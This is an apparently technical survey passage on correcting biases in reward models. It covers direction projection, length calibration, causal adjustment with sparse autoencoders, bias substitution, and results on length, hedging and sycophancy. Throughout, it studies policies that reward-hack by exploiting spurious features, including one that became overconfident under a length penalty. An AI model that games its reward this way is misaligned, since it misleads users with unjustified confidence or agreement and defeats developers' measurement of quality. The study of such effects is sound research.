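Retraining a reward classifier for every newly discovered bias takes substantial resources, so some researchers instead correct the trained classifier by editing its internal representation of an answer or adjusting its score. They usually test these corrections by using the classifier to select among sampled answers, and rarely by training a policy against it.

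### Projecting out a direction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, work on the vector $h$ that the classifier's backbone computes for a prompt and answer, just before the layer that turns it into a score. To find the direction for verbosity, they take a concise and a verbose correct solution to each of many school mathematics problems and average the vectors in each group. The direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

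$$p=\frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}}-\bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{verbose}}-\bar h_{\text{concise}}\rVert}.$$

They then subtract from every vector its component along $p$:

$$h_{\text{null}}=h-(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

This step is a null-space projection. To correct several biases at once, they make the directions perpendicular to each other and subtract every component.

If the last layer is linear with weights $w$, the new score is

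$$w^{\top}h_{\text{null}}=\big(w-(w^{\top}p)\,p\big)^{\top}h,$$

so the whole correction amounts to new weights in the last layer. It also follows that the verbose and concise solutions that defined $p$ now get the same average score, because their averages differ only along $p$. Individual pairs can still get different scores, since a rewrite may change the vector in other directions that cancel out on average. The projection therefore guarantees an average effect of zero on those pairs, which is weaker than counterfactual invariance.

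The result depends on which answers define the direction. If a developer compared all apologetic answers in a safety dataset with all the others, the direction would also represent refusing, and projecting it out would remove much of the information the classifier uses to judge safety. Using pairs of answers that differ only in the apology avoids this.

### Reward models that penalize verbose answers

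Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on GSM8K problems. Each model compared an incorrect solution with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or rewritten to be verbose (477 words). A model without length bias would choose the correct solution equally often in both cases.

| Reward model | Concise, original | Concise, projected | Verbose, original | Verbose, projected |
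|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, has the familiar bias toward long answers. Its apparent skill at recognizing verbose correct solutions comes only from this bias, and without it the model performs near chance on both kinds of solution.

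The four newer models have the opposite bias. The AllenAI model's accuracy falls by 25 points when the correct solution is verbose, and the projection recovers 19 of those points. Developers trained these models on data curated to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. That is plausible, but they did not compare the models with versions trained on uncurated data. The verbose solutions may also be slightly worse, since a language model padded them to two or three times their original length. A small penalty for padding would be reasonable, but not one large enough to rank a wrong answer above a right one.

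The AllenAI model penalizes added length in the controlled test, but its scores on RewardBench2 have a positive rank correlation of 0.37 with length, perhaps because longer answers in the benchmark are better. A developer who relied on this correlation would penalize length further and make the overcorrection worse.

### Hedging and the strength of the correction

The same technique also reduced the penalty for hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After the projection, this penalty was within 4 points of zero for every model.

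The models' remaining preferences were also more sensible. Skywork Llama 8B originally favoured the unhedged version of a correct answer almost every time on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. After the projection, it did so in 65% of cases on questions it ranked correctly but in only 34% on questions it got wrong, so its preference for a confident tone now depended on whether it could identify the correct answer.

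Removing a direction completely can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues tested explicit statements of low, medium or high confidence, and measured how well a model's preferred confidence level correlated with whether it had ranked the answers correctly. For Skywork Qwen 8B, full projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the AllenAI model, stated confidence was partly informative, and full projection removed the useful part, lowering the correlation from 0.27 to 0.10. Subtracting only half of each component raised it to 0.33.

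The projection can also shrink the scores. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers on RewardBench2 from 20.2 to 5.2. A uniform change of scale does not affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. In reinforcement learning, a uniform reduction of that size would act like making the KL penalty almost four times as strong.

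The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3% across the five models. Statistical tests ruled out a loss of 5 points or more, but that margin is loose because the five best models on the benchmark's leaderboard are only about 5 points apart.

### Best-of-64 selection

In the best-of-n experiments, a small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model chose one. For AlpacaEval, a set of general prompts, Fein and colleagues found a new length direction from the two longest and two shortest answers to each of 293 prompts, then tested the effect of removing it on 512 other prompts. For each reward model, they averaged the within-prompt correlation between score and length over the test prompts. The mean absolute value of this correlation across the five reward models fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

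The corrected models selected better answers than the uncorrected ones in four of the five cases, as measured by a length-adjusted win rate. The gains were small for the newer models (51.5% to 51.8%) and larger for DeBERTa (54.4%). The AllenAI model's selections got worse (46.2%). The longest and shortest answers to a prompt also differ in content, so this direction may have included useful information, which could explain the decline.

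On GSM8K, where correctness is easy to check, the mean size of the within-prompt correlation with length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models stayed at about 69.4% on average. Their correlations had been between −0.024 and 0.030 before the correction, so length had hardly affected selection and removing its influence could improve accuracy only slightly.

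### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question and measured two rates. Harmful agreement is how often a model that initially ranks the right answer highest switches to a suggested wrong one. Helpful agreement is how often a model that initially ranks a wrong answer highest switches to the suggested right one. They then projected out the direction that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing.

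They tested five models on four datasets. Whenever harmful agreement fell in one of the 20 combinations, helpful agreement fell too. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the projection cut Skywork Qwen 8B's harmful agreement from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also cut helpful agreement from 57.0% to 16.8%. The AllenAI model's harmful agreement fell only from 55.4% to 52.4%, while its helpful agreement fell from 78.0% to 19.6%. Whether a tradeoff like Skywork's is worthwhile depends on how often users are right when the classifier is wrong.

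A second experiment helps explain the difference between length and sycophancy. The researchers trained linear classifiers to separate two kinds of answer using the reward models' internal vectors, and measured their success by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For verbose and concise answers, the AUC was between 0.84 and 1.00, and removing a single direction from the vectors reduced it to between 0.51 and 0.77. For harmful and helpful agreement, it was only 0.49 to 0.77 even before any removal. These two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the user is right, so a classifier could separate them only if the vectors represented which suggestions are true. A reward model that represented this reliably would be less likely to reward agreement with a user who is wrong.

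### Subtracting the average effect of length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the score without access to the classifier's internals. They treat it as the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y)=r^{*}(x,y)+b(|y|).$$

To estimate $b$, they collect many scored answers and fit a smooth curve $\hat r(|y|)$ to the scores as a function of length. They use local regression, which estimates each point on the curve from answers of similar length and gives the closest ones the most weight. They then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. Calibrating 300,000 answers takes 30 seconds on one processor.

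The curve equals the bias, apart from a constant, only if answers of different lengths are equally good on average. Otherwise, subtracting the curve also removes real differences in quality. Wang and colleagues' penalty can do the same.

On RewardBench, the best variant raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models. Huang and colleagues also scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to train policies with DPO. Calibration raised the length-adjusted win rate by about 9.5 points for a Llama 3 policy and about 7 for a Gemma 2 policy. A fixed penalty per character achieved most of these gains, so the fitted curve contributed less than correcting for length at all.

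Lamparth and colleagues repeated the calibration on the five newer and older reward models that Fein and colleagues had used, with the same best-of-64 procedure. On AlpacaEval, it appeared to work very well. When they pooled the answers to all prompts, the mean size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the results were different:

| Reward model | Length correlation, original | Length correlation, projected | Length correlation, calibrated | Win rate, projected | Win rate, calibrated |
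|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

After calibration, the correlation within prompts was negative for all four leading models and stronger than before for three of them. On GSM8K, calibration erred in the opposite direction, leaving all five correlations positive. Those of the four leading models were stronger than before, and the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

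The correlation within prompts is still an imperfect guide to true reward. Calibrated Skywork Qwen 0.6B had the strongest bias in the table but a win rate above 50%, while the projected AllenAI model had almost no length correlation and the lowest win rate. Neither comparison measured whether selection had shifted toward other spurious features.

The re-evaluation is also a limited test of calibration. The two papers share authors and report the same runs, so they are not independent evidence that projection is better. Huang and colleagues let users weaken the correction when its assumption fails, but Lamparth and colleagues applied it at full strength. Huang and colleagues trained their policies with two reward models they had found to be strongly biased toward length. Calibration can help with such models and still overcorrect newer ones, which have little length bias left within prompts.

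### How the pooled correlation misleads

Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, while a pooled correlation also compares answers to different prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for a definition and has answers of 100 and 300 words, both with a score of 1. Another asks for an essay and has answers of 500 and 700 words, both with a score of 6. Length makes no difference to the score within either prompt, yet the pooled correlation between length and score is 0.89.

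The best straight line through the four points rises by 1 point per 100 words. Subtracting it gives these scores:

| Prompt | Words | Original score | Fitted line | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Definition | 300 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Essay | 500 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Essay | 700 | 6 | 6.5 | −0.5 |

The pooled correlation is now zero, but the shorter answer scores 2 points higher on both prompts. The calibration would even reverse a real difference in quality. If the longer answer to each prompt had a 1-point advantage from better content, the line would rise by 1.1 points per 100 words, and the shorter answer would still score 1.2 points higher after calibration. Local regression replaces the line with a curve, but it also averages over different prompts wherever their answers overlap in length.

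The difference in score between the two prompts may not mean anything. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer to the essay prompt would not change the loss. The pooled trend therefore partly reflects per-prompt offsets that the training data do not determine.

This could also explain why the error changed direction on GSM8K. Harder problems need longer solutions and probably receive lower scores, so the pooled trend would slope downward, and subtracting it would reward length. Fitting the curve after subtracting each prompt's average score and average length would remove the differences between prompts, although it would still treat any real advantage of longer answers as bias.

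### Backdoor adjustment in a process reward model

The corrections described so far start from a named feature. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song et al., 2025) instead starts from examples of exploitation and searches for the features responsible. It corrects process reward models, which score each step of a solution. A language model proposes next steps, and a search procedure keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores. In one example of exploitation, a step that required $x$ to be at least 5 and at most −5 scored 0.973.

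Their causal graph contains a confounder $Z$, meaning a common cause of two other variables. Here $Z$ is a pattern of wording that influences both the reasoning $X$ and the score $Y$ without affecting correctness. The standard remedy is backdoor adjustment:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X=x)]=\sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,Z=z]\,P(Z=z).$$

The adjusted score averages over all values of $Z$, weighting each by its overall frequency, so it no longer depends on the value that accompanied $x$.

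Song and colleagues apply the formula in three stages:

- They train sparse autoencoders on the reward model's activations. These networks re-express each activation as a combination of many features, of which only some are active at a time.
- They label steps that are wrong but score highly as reward hacking, and select the features whose average activation differs significantly between these steps and all others.
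- When scoring a new step, they set the selected features to a range of values, let the reward model compute a score for each, and take the weighted average.

If the score depends linearly on a feature, this average equals the score at the feature's mean value. Suppose the score is $c+0.3z$, where $c$ is the rest of the score and $z$ averages 0.2. Every step then gets $c+0.06$, so the feature no longer affects the ranking. The adjustment here has the same effect as projecting the feature out. Averaging matters only when the feature's effect is nonlinear or depends on other features.

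The method improved accuracy in all 12 combinations of three policies, two reward models and two datasets. The average rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Accuracy is the share of final answers that were correct, so this is a gain in true reward. The averages were nearly identical whether the search kept two partial solutions or four, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last under much stronger optimization.

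The gain may not come from removing a confounder. Backdoor adjustment requires that $Z$ is not an effect of $X$, but the reward model computes its features from the reasoning text. The text also determines each feature's value, so the data never contain the same step with a different value. Editing the activation produces a score for that case, but the score may not match the conditional expectation in the formula. Any confounder that the selected features do not represent also remains.

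The selection test does not establish whether a feature is unrelated to correctness. Every step in the reward-hacking group is wrong, while the other group contains all the correct steps, so a feature that detects errors could pass the test as easily as a stylistic one. Averaging over an error-detecting feature would discard information about correctness. The higher accuracy suggests that the useful removals outweighed any such losses.

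In an ablation, intervening on the selected features lowered the scores of reward-hacking steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed the scores of other steps, while intervening on random features had almost no effect. Random features are a weak control because many of them may have no influence on the score. Features that influence the score as strongly as the selected ones but are not associated with reward hacking would have been a better control.

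The labels may also be unreliable. Two solutions that the paper presents as further examples of reward hacking are correct as printed. In one, the base-2 logarithms of three roots add up to 5, so the product of the roots is 32. The equation makes that product equal to $-a/8$, so $a=-256$, which is the solution's answer. If such mistakes are common in the labelled data, the reward model may have been right to use some of the selected features.

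## How exploitation moves to another feature

After a correction, the policy may produce more of another spurious feature that the classifier still rewards. Lamparth and colleagues define this outcome, bias substitution, by comparing the optimal policy for the original score with the optimal policy for the corrected score, using the same KL coefficient $\beta$. They compare the two policies' true reward and check whether the average of any spurious feature that the correction did not target has changed.

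| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

In this scheme, a feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it, given the prompt and the other features. Contaminated success means that exploitation moves to another feature but the policy still improves. The earlier example with two independent spurious features was a contaminated success, because the policy exploited the second feature more but the peak gain in true reward still doubled.

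The definition of harmful substitution covers both increases and decreases in the policy's use of another spurious feature. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, the two spurious features have a correlation of 0.5, and removing the first from the score makes the policy use less of the second as well. True reward falls because the first feature was also correlated with quality. The paper classifies this as harmful substitution, but overcorrection would be a better name because no exploitation has moved to another feature.

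### An example with correlated features

The numbers in this example are invented, but the setting follows a Gaussian model from the same paper. True reward is the quality $q$ of an answer. The classifier also rewards length $l$ and stated confidence $k$:

$$r = q + 0.5\,l + 0.5\,k.$$

Across the starting policy's answers, length, confidence and quality are each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Longer answers are somewhat better (a correlation of 0.3 between length and quality). They also sound less confident (a correlation of −0.6), because hedging adds words. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

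For a linear score and Gaussian features, the KL-regularized optimum keeps the variances and correlations and only moves the averages. With $\beta=1$ they move to $\Sigma c$, where $c=(1,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ holds the weights in the score and $\Sigma$ is the correlation matrix:

- Quality: $1+0.3\times0.5=1.15$
- Length: $0.3+0.5-0.6\times0.5=0.5$
- Confidence: $0.5-0.6\times0.5=0.2$

Confidence rises only a little, even though the score rewards it as much as it rewards length, because the policy also writes longer answers, which contain more hedging.

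Suppose a developer removes length from the score. Average length drops from 0.5 to 0, as intended, but confidence rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and quality falls from 1.15 to 1.00. Some of that fall comes from weaker optimization, because the KL divergence, which equals $\tfrac12 c^{\top}\Sigma c$ here, drops from 0.75 to 0.625 nats. Lowering $\beta$ until the divergence is back at 0.75 nats raises quality to 1.10, still below the original 1.15. Harmful bias substitution therefore occurs both at equal $\beta$ and at equal KL divergence.

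If all the correlations are zero, the same edit raises quality from 1.00 to 1.10 at equal KL divergence. The policy no longer uses divergence on length, and most of what this frees goes into quality. At equal $\beta$, however, quality and confidence do not change, so the correction would count as "no effect" under Lamparth and colleagues' scheme. Whether a correction appears to work can therefore depend on whether the experimenter holds KL divergence or $\beta$ constant.

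### When removing a feature helps

In the correlated case, correcting confidence alone also lowers quality, while correcting both features raises it. All values in this table are for a divergence of 0.75 nats.

| Spurious features in the score | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and confidence | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| Confidence only | 0.00 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Length only | 0.79 | −0.30 | 1.13 |
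| Neither | 0.37 | 0.00 | 1.22 |

The two errors partly cancel in the original score, because answers that gain points for length tend to lose points for hedging. Removing one leaves the other with nothing to offset it. Even the perfect score favors longer answers, because better answers are longer.

A short formula covers all four rows. The optimum moves average quality by $\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)/\beta$ at a divergence of $K=\mathrm{Var}(r)/2\beta^2$. Eliminating $\beta$, and using the fact that quality has variance 1, gives

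$$\text{gain in quality}=\sqrt{2K}\;\mathrm{corr}(q,r).$$

So in this model, a correction helps exactly when it raises the correlation between score and true reward across the starting policy's answers. Removing length lowers that correlation from 0.94 to 0.89.

Length can be useful in a flawed score if it correlates with quality or counteracts another bias. With the other numbers unchanged, removing length helps only if its correlation with confidence is above −0.29. If length and confidence are uncorrelated, removing length helps as long as its correlation with quality is below 0.58. A partial correction can also work better than a full one. If the developer can change only the weight on length, the best value is 0.375, which raises quality slightly, to about 1.16.

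The model does not reproduce the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured, because its true reward is linear and never falls as optimization continues. It also assumes that overconfidence neither raises nor lowers the true reward. If overconfident answers mislead readers, removing length does more damage than the table shows.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real policy. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The classifier was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. From its score they subtracted a charge for length:

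$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in }y}{100}.$$

The experiment used penalty strengths of $\lambda=0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. Every policy trained for 600 steps with the same KL coefficient. The table compares no penalty ($\lambda=0$) with the strongest penalty ($\lambda=8$).

| Measure | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
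| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The AUROC is the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so at 0.5, confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, did not change. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model flipped its answer, showed no statistically significant change.

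Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, so the penalty caused the changes, not reinforcement learning alone. The researchers explain the changes by arguing that penalizing length discourages hedging. At $\lambda=8$, a ten-word hedge lowers the reward by about one point. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower, so dropping the hedge can raise the reward for both reasons.

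### Does a length penalty count as debiasing?

A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount per token however much the score already depended on length, whereas causal debiasing tries to stop length from affecting the score. Lamparth and colleagues describe the penalty as their standard correction with a fixed coefficient in place of an estimated one. The estimate matters a great deal here, because in Fein and colleagues' tests a Skywork Llama 8B reward model, probably the same one, already ranked verbose correct solutions too low. A fixed penalty would strengthen that bias against length, while a method that aimed to remove the effect of length might have subtracted very little.

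The unpenalized runs also showed no loss of accuracy, so there was no sign that exploiting length had done damage for a correction to repair. The experiment therefore shows that a correction can make a reasonably healthy training run worse. It doesn't test whether debiasing helps when a policy really is exploiting length.

The penalty may also have harmed the answers directly. A small model may do better on trivia if it first writes down some related facts, and the penalty discourages that. Choosing among given options needs less text, which would fit the unchanged MMLU score. If this explanation is right, the rise in confidence didn't cause the loss of accuracy. The size of the effects also fits, since stated confidence rose by 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, and sounding sure of a fact doesn't make it wrong. Lamparth and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish these explanations, since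 it requires only that another spurious feature changes and that true reward fails to rise. Telling the starting model to answer in about 170 tokens, with no further training, would show how much brevity alone lowers accuracy.

Even so, the shift in confidence is evidence that exploitation moved to another feature. The penalty changed the reward for length but not the reward for sounding sure, yet the policy ended up stating more confidence with less justification, as the fall in AUROC shows. Causal methods that suppress length more gently could have the same side effect on a smaller scale, because hedges add words whatever technique the developer uses.

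### Length-regularized preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues reported a related result two years earlier. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO with and without a length correction, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. According to Lamparth and colleagues' derivation, DPO with this correction has the same ideal optimum as the KL-regularized objective with a fixed penalty per token. The two experiments therefore tested much the same correction, though training on a fixed set of preferences may not reach that optimum.

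Both versions overoptimized, with win rates that rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. The correction did change the shape of the curve. When the researchers adjusted win rates for length, the corrected model did better than the standard model. Without that adjustment, it did worse at some KL budgets, apparently where the KL constraint was loosest. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the correction does not alleviate overoptimization and "might even exacerbate it".

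They infer from this that policies exploit features besides length, which is plausible, but they did not measure any other feature. The decline could equally come from errors unrelated to any nameable feature, such as noise in the preference labels. GPT-4 may also rate longer summaries higher, in which case the unadjusted win rates understate the corrected model's performance.

A second measurement suggests which policies a length correction is most likely to help. DPO has no separate classifier, but the log ratio between the trained and the starting policy's probabilities acts as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues regressed this implicit reward on length and found that length explained more of the variance for smaller models and smaller KL budgets. They hypothesize that models with limited capacity fall back on simple features. If that is right, larger policies under stronger optimization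 would depend less on length and more on features that are harder to name, so a length correction would restrain them less.

### The same pattern in image classifiers

Computer vision has the cleanest measurements of how correcting one spurious feature affects another, because experimenters can build images from parts. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) pasted a car and a second object onto each background. The task was to tell urban car types, such as sedans, from country ones, such as trucks. In the training images, the background matched the car type 95% of the time (an alley for a sedan, a forest road for a truck), and so did the object (a fire hydrant for a sedan, a cow for a truck). Only 0.25% of the images had both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

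Some of the correction methods use labels for the spurious features. One of these, Group DRO, gives extra weight to the groups of images on which the classifier does worst. Another discards images until all groups are the same size. The researchers gave these methods labels for the background, the object or both. The table shows accuracy on test images in which one or both cues point to the wrong answer.

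| Method | Labels used | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | Background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | Object | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO | Both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Equal group sizes | Background | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Equal group sizes | Object | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
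| Equal group sizes | Both | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Correcting for one cue always made the classifier worse on images where only the other cue misled it. With equal group sizes and labels for the object alone, accuracy on images with the wrong background fell from 82.3% to 32.9%. Two other methods showed the same pattern.

Methods that detect spurious features automatically also reduced reliance on one feature while increasing it on another. One of them, EIIL, uses the mistakes of a briefly trained classifier to infer which images contain a misleading cue. After one pass through the data, that classifier relies mainly on the background, so EIIL corrects for the background. The accuracy lost to a wrong background falls from 15.3 points to 4.2, but the accuracy lost to a wrong object rises from 11.2 to 24.7. After two passes, the classifier relies more on the object and EIIL's results reverse,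 with losses of 21.5 points for the background and 6.8 for the object. Reward classifiers meant to handle spurious features without a list may likewise correct only for whichever feature dominates at the time of detection.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect on ImageNet, but the evidence there is weaker. Many training images of cartons carry a watermark, so classifiers learn to treat watermarks as a sign of a carton. Adding a watermark to the test images raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points for an ordinary classifier and by 36 points for one trained to ignore texture. The ImageNet test set has only 50 images of cartons, so the six-point difference is three images. Most of the other increases on ImageNet were below 10% of the original effect.

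### Lost support or greater reliance

Li and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy as greater reliance on the uncorrected cue. This can happen when a classifier is retrained from scratch. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains that models tend to pick up a spurious feature when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant ones, and that correcting one such feature leaves the others in place.

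*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that accuracy can fall without any increase in reliance on a cue. In its linear model, each cue adds its weight to the total if it agrees with the true label and subtracts it otherwise. The weight is the log-odds that the cue is right, so a cue that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.9. Suppose the car itself has a weight of 2.0, and the background and the object each have a weight of 2.9. If only the object misleads, the total is $2.0+2.9-2.9=2.0$, and the classifier is right. Once training removes the background, the total is $2.0-2.9=-0.9$, and the classifier is wrong. The weight on the object is unchanged, but the background had been cancelling the object's error, much as length and hedging cancel in the Gaussian example.

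In the same model, the worst case always improves. When both cues mislead, the total rises from −3.9 to −0.9. Alavi proves that removing more cues never lowers accuracy on the worst group of inputs, even when it lowers accuracy on others. In Li and colleagues' table, every correction raised accuracy on images where both cues were wrong. In Alavi's simulations, the theory predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy. The classifier gets every group right once the relevant feature outweighs the remaining spurious ones, so not every cue has to be removed.

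This gives some grounds for optimism about safety classifiers. Suppose a harmful answer's content subtracts 2.0 from its score, while two spurious features, say an apology and a formal tone, each add 2.9. The total is 3.8, and the answer passes. If the classifier stops rewarding one feature, the score falls to 0.9 and the answer still passes. If it stops rewarding both, the score falls to −2.0 and it rejects the answer. An attacker who can freely add every spurious feature always gains less from a classifier that rewards fewer of them. A policy under a KL penalty can't add them freely, because every change increases its divergence and features occur together in the answers it already tends to write. For such a policy, debiasing can lower the score of the worst possible answer and still make the average answer worse.

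Alavi also derives what share of the edits can be faulty before a classifier that learns invariance from automatically edited examples fails on the worst group. A faulty edit changes the relevant content but keeps the old label. If the relevant feature predicts the label correctly 95% of the time and one uncorrected cue does so 80% of the time, the limit is about 17% of the accepted edits. With no uncorrected cues, it is 50%. Edits therefore need more careful checking when data augmentation targets a single cue than when it covers all of them.

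### Correlated features in real answers

Whether exploitation moves, and in which direction, depends heavily on how features correlate in a policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues measured two such features, length and sycophancy, in 14,375 answers by eight language models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had found the writer at fault. A language model judged whether each answer endorsed the writer's conduct.

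Answers that endorsed the writer were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for the model and the prompt. Perhaps telling people that they behaved badly takes more explaining. When the researchers asked separately for a bare verdict, the verdicts had no reliable association with length (a difference of 15.0 characters, with an interval from −0.3 to 30.3).

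A length penalty should therefore slightly favor sycophantic answers. At roughly four characters per token, the 124.5-character difference is about 31 tokens, worth 2.5 points of reward at $\lambda=8$. Yet the GRPO experiment found no significant change in sycophancy. The two measurements may concern different behaviors, since flipping an answer is not the same as approving of someone's conduct. The reward model's other preferences may also have outweighed the 2.5 points. Either way, the correlation shows only that exploitation could move to sycophancy.

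### Corrections without visible substitution

Some corrections raised true reward in ways that are hard to reconcile with bias substitution. CausalRM and the adjustment by Song and colleagues both led to more correct answers in mathematics, which would be unlikely if exploitation had moved to an equally harmful feature. CROME lowered the share of unsafe answers with little change in refusals of harmless prompts.

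The image experiments contain exceptions too. Spectral decoupling penalizes large outputs without targeting a particular feature. With it, a wrong object lowered accuracy by 3.6 points instead of 11.2, a wrong background still lowered it by about 15, and the loss when both were wrong nearly halved. Li and colleagues' own method did better, with losses of 2.1 points for a wrong object, 2.7 for a wrong background and 5.9 for both. It trains a separate final layer for each known cue and combines the layers according to the type of image. This requires a complete list of the cues, which developers of reward classifiers do not have.

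Lamparth and colleagues classified 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning. For five of the methods, true reward fell in at least one reported setting, counting their own re-evaluations of two methods. Twelve others reported a gain in true reward for an optimized policy but did not track a stated set of other spurious features, and the remaining 13 did not measure true reward on an optimized policy. None of the 30 measured how confident the optimized policy sounded.

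The paper argues that the results of those twelve are compatible even with harmful substitution. But its own definition of harmful substitution excludes a real gain in true reward, so the argument holds only if the reported gains are not real. This is a serious possibility for win rates, because a judge that favors confident answers, as the classifier does, would count overconfidence as an improvement. It is much less likely for the share of correct answers in mathematics. Contaminated success is still possible there, meaning that the policy may have picked up a new habit that lowers true reward by less than the correction raised it.

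## Why a test on fixed data cannot show that a bias is gone

Developers usually test a debiased classifier on audit data, a fixed set of answers that they score before and after the correction. This test takes little compute and directly shows how a feature affects the score. But the optimized policy writes answers that differ from the audit data, so a correction can remove a bias on the audit data and leave it in place, or even strengthen it, on the policy's answers.

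### Corrections that pass by construction

Lamparth and colleagues describe a standard correction for length. The developer fits the score as a weighted sum of several features over the audit data, then subtracts the length term:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-g\,l(x,y),$$

where $l$ is the length of the answer and $g$ is its fitted weight. If the developer repeats the fit with $r'$ on the same data, the weight on length is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. This follows from the algebra of least squares, so the test can't fail, whatever $g$ was really measuring. Using held-out answers from the same source only adds a check on sampling error.

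The weight on length can be different for other answers. Suppose length contributes $0.5\,l+0.2\,l^2$ to the score, with $l$ in standard deviations from the audit average. If length is normally distributed in the audit data, the fitted slope is 0.5. The correction subtracts $0.5\,l$, and the remaining $0.2\,l^2$ is uncorrelated with length in that data. If a policy's answers are on average 2 standard deviations longer, with the same spread, the slope among them is 1.3 before the correction and 0.8 after it. If they are 2 standard deviations shorter than the audit average, the correction makes the bias worse by changing the slope from −0.3 to −0.8.

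Calibration by pooled length trends failed for a similar reason: it nearly removed the correlation across prompts but often strengthened the one within prompts.

### Different audit data, different outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections as success, contaminated success, substitution, overcorrection or no effect, based on how true reward and the untargeted spurious features change between two optimized policies. They add another category for corrections whose outcome depends on the choice of audit data.

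Their example again has a score with a squared term. The correction lowers true reward by 0.10 when the audit answers contain as much of the targeted feature as the starting policy's answers do. With the same classifier, starting policy and KL coefficient, it raises true reward by 0.14 when the audit answers average 1.5 standard deviations less of the feature.

The second case counts as a contaminated success, even though the policy ends up with more of the feature that the developer wanted to suppress, by about 0.7 standard deviations according to the paper's formulas. Among those audit answers, the score falls as the feature increases, so the fitted weight is negative, and subtracting it rewards the feature more. True reward rises only because the feature happens to correlate with quality. The categories don't reflect changes in the targeted feature, so an evaluator should report those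 as well.

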